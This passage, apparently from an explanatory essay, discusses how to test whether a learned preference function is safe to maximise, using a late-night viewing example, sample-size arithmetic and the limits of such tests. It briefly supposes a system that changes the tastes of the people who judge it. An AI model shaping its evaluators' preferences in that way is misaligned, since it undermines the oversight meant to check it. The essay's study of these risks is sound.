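6. The researchers compare these rankings with the function's.

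The search matters because random checks can miss the outcomes that a function ranks highest. In the earlier example, the score was wrong about only two videos in 100, but a machine that maximises the score plays one of those two first. A researcher who checks 20 of the videos at random has a 64% chance of seeing neither.

Suppose people agree with the function on 85 of 100 pairs from their past choices, but on only 40 of 100 pairs that include its top selections. The function would predict well but still be unsafe to maximise. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error on the second figure is about ten points, so the researchers would need more pairs to be sure that people reject most of the selections. They should also measure how often people agree with their own earlier rankings. If people do so only 75% of the time, the function is unlikely to match them 95% of the time.

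In the late-night example, each person could spend two weeks with a machine that maximises the 11 p.m. function, two weeks with one that maximises the week-ahead function and two weeks with neither, in random order. The first machine would keep finding episodes that are hard to turn off, and the second would turn the screen off every night. People would then say, both in the morning and late at night, which two weeks they would repeat. A consistent preference for the dark screen would support the temptation account, and a consistent preference for the endless episodes would support the discipline account. Many people might prefer the two weeks with neither machine, which would suggest that neither function describes what they endorse, even if each exactly fits the choices it came from.

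### What the tests can't reach

Some outcomes are too large to try. Nobody can live in two versions of a city for thirty years and then rank them, so people would have to judge descriptions, which leave out most of what they would care about. Rare failures are also hard to find. If 1% of a machine's selections were unacceptable, 300 randomly chosen tests would have about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, a machine that made a million selections would produce about 10,000 unacceptable outcomes.

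The system may also change the tastes of the people who judge it. Researchers can ask people who have never used the system, but those people don't know what it is like. *Constructive Alignment* adds that asking about a preference can help to form one, so even a careful test isn't neutral. Comparing users with a control group can show that the system changed people's judgements, but not whether the change was for the better.

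Every test also needs a normative assumption. To check understanding, an analyst has to decide which facts matter. Demand for a lock counts against the late nights only if a person's preferences when planning have more authority than their preferences on the sofa, while relying on hindsight ratings gives that authority to their preferences the next day. Even for the direct test, someone has to decide what people should know and how long they should have to think.

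Using several tests makes the result less dependent on any one of these assumptions. If someone buys the lock in private, keeps it on for months, prefers their early nights in hindsight, and still prefers them after hearing the best case for staying up, anyone who claims that this person would endorse the late nights on reflection has to reject several assumptions at once. If the tests give conflicting results, researchers can't determine which assumption to keep by collecting more data of the same kind.
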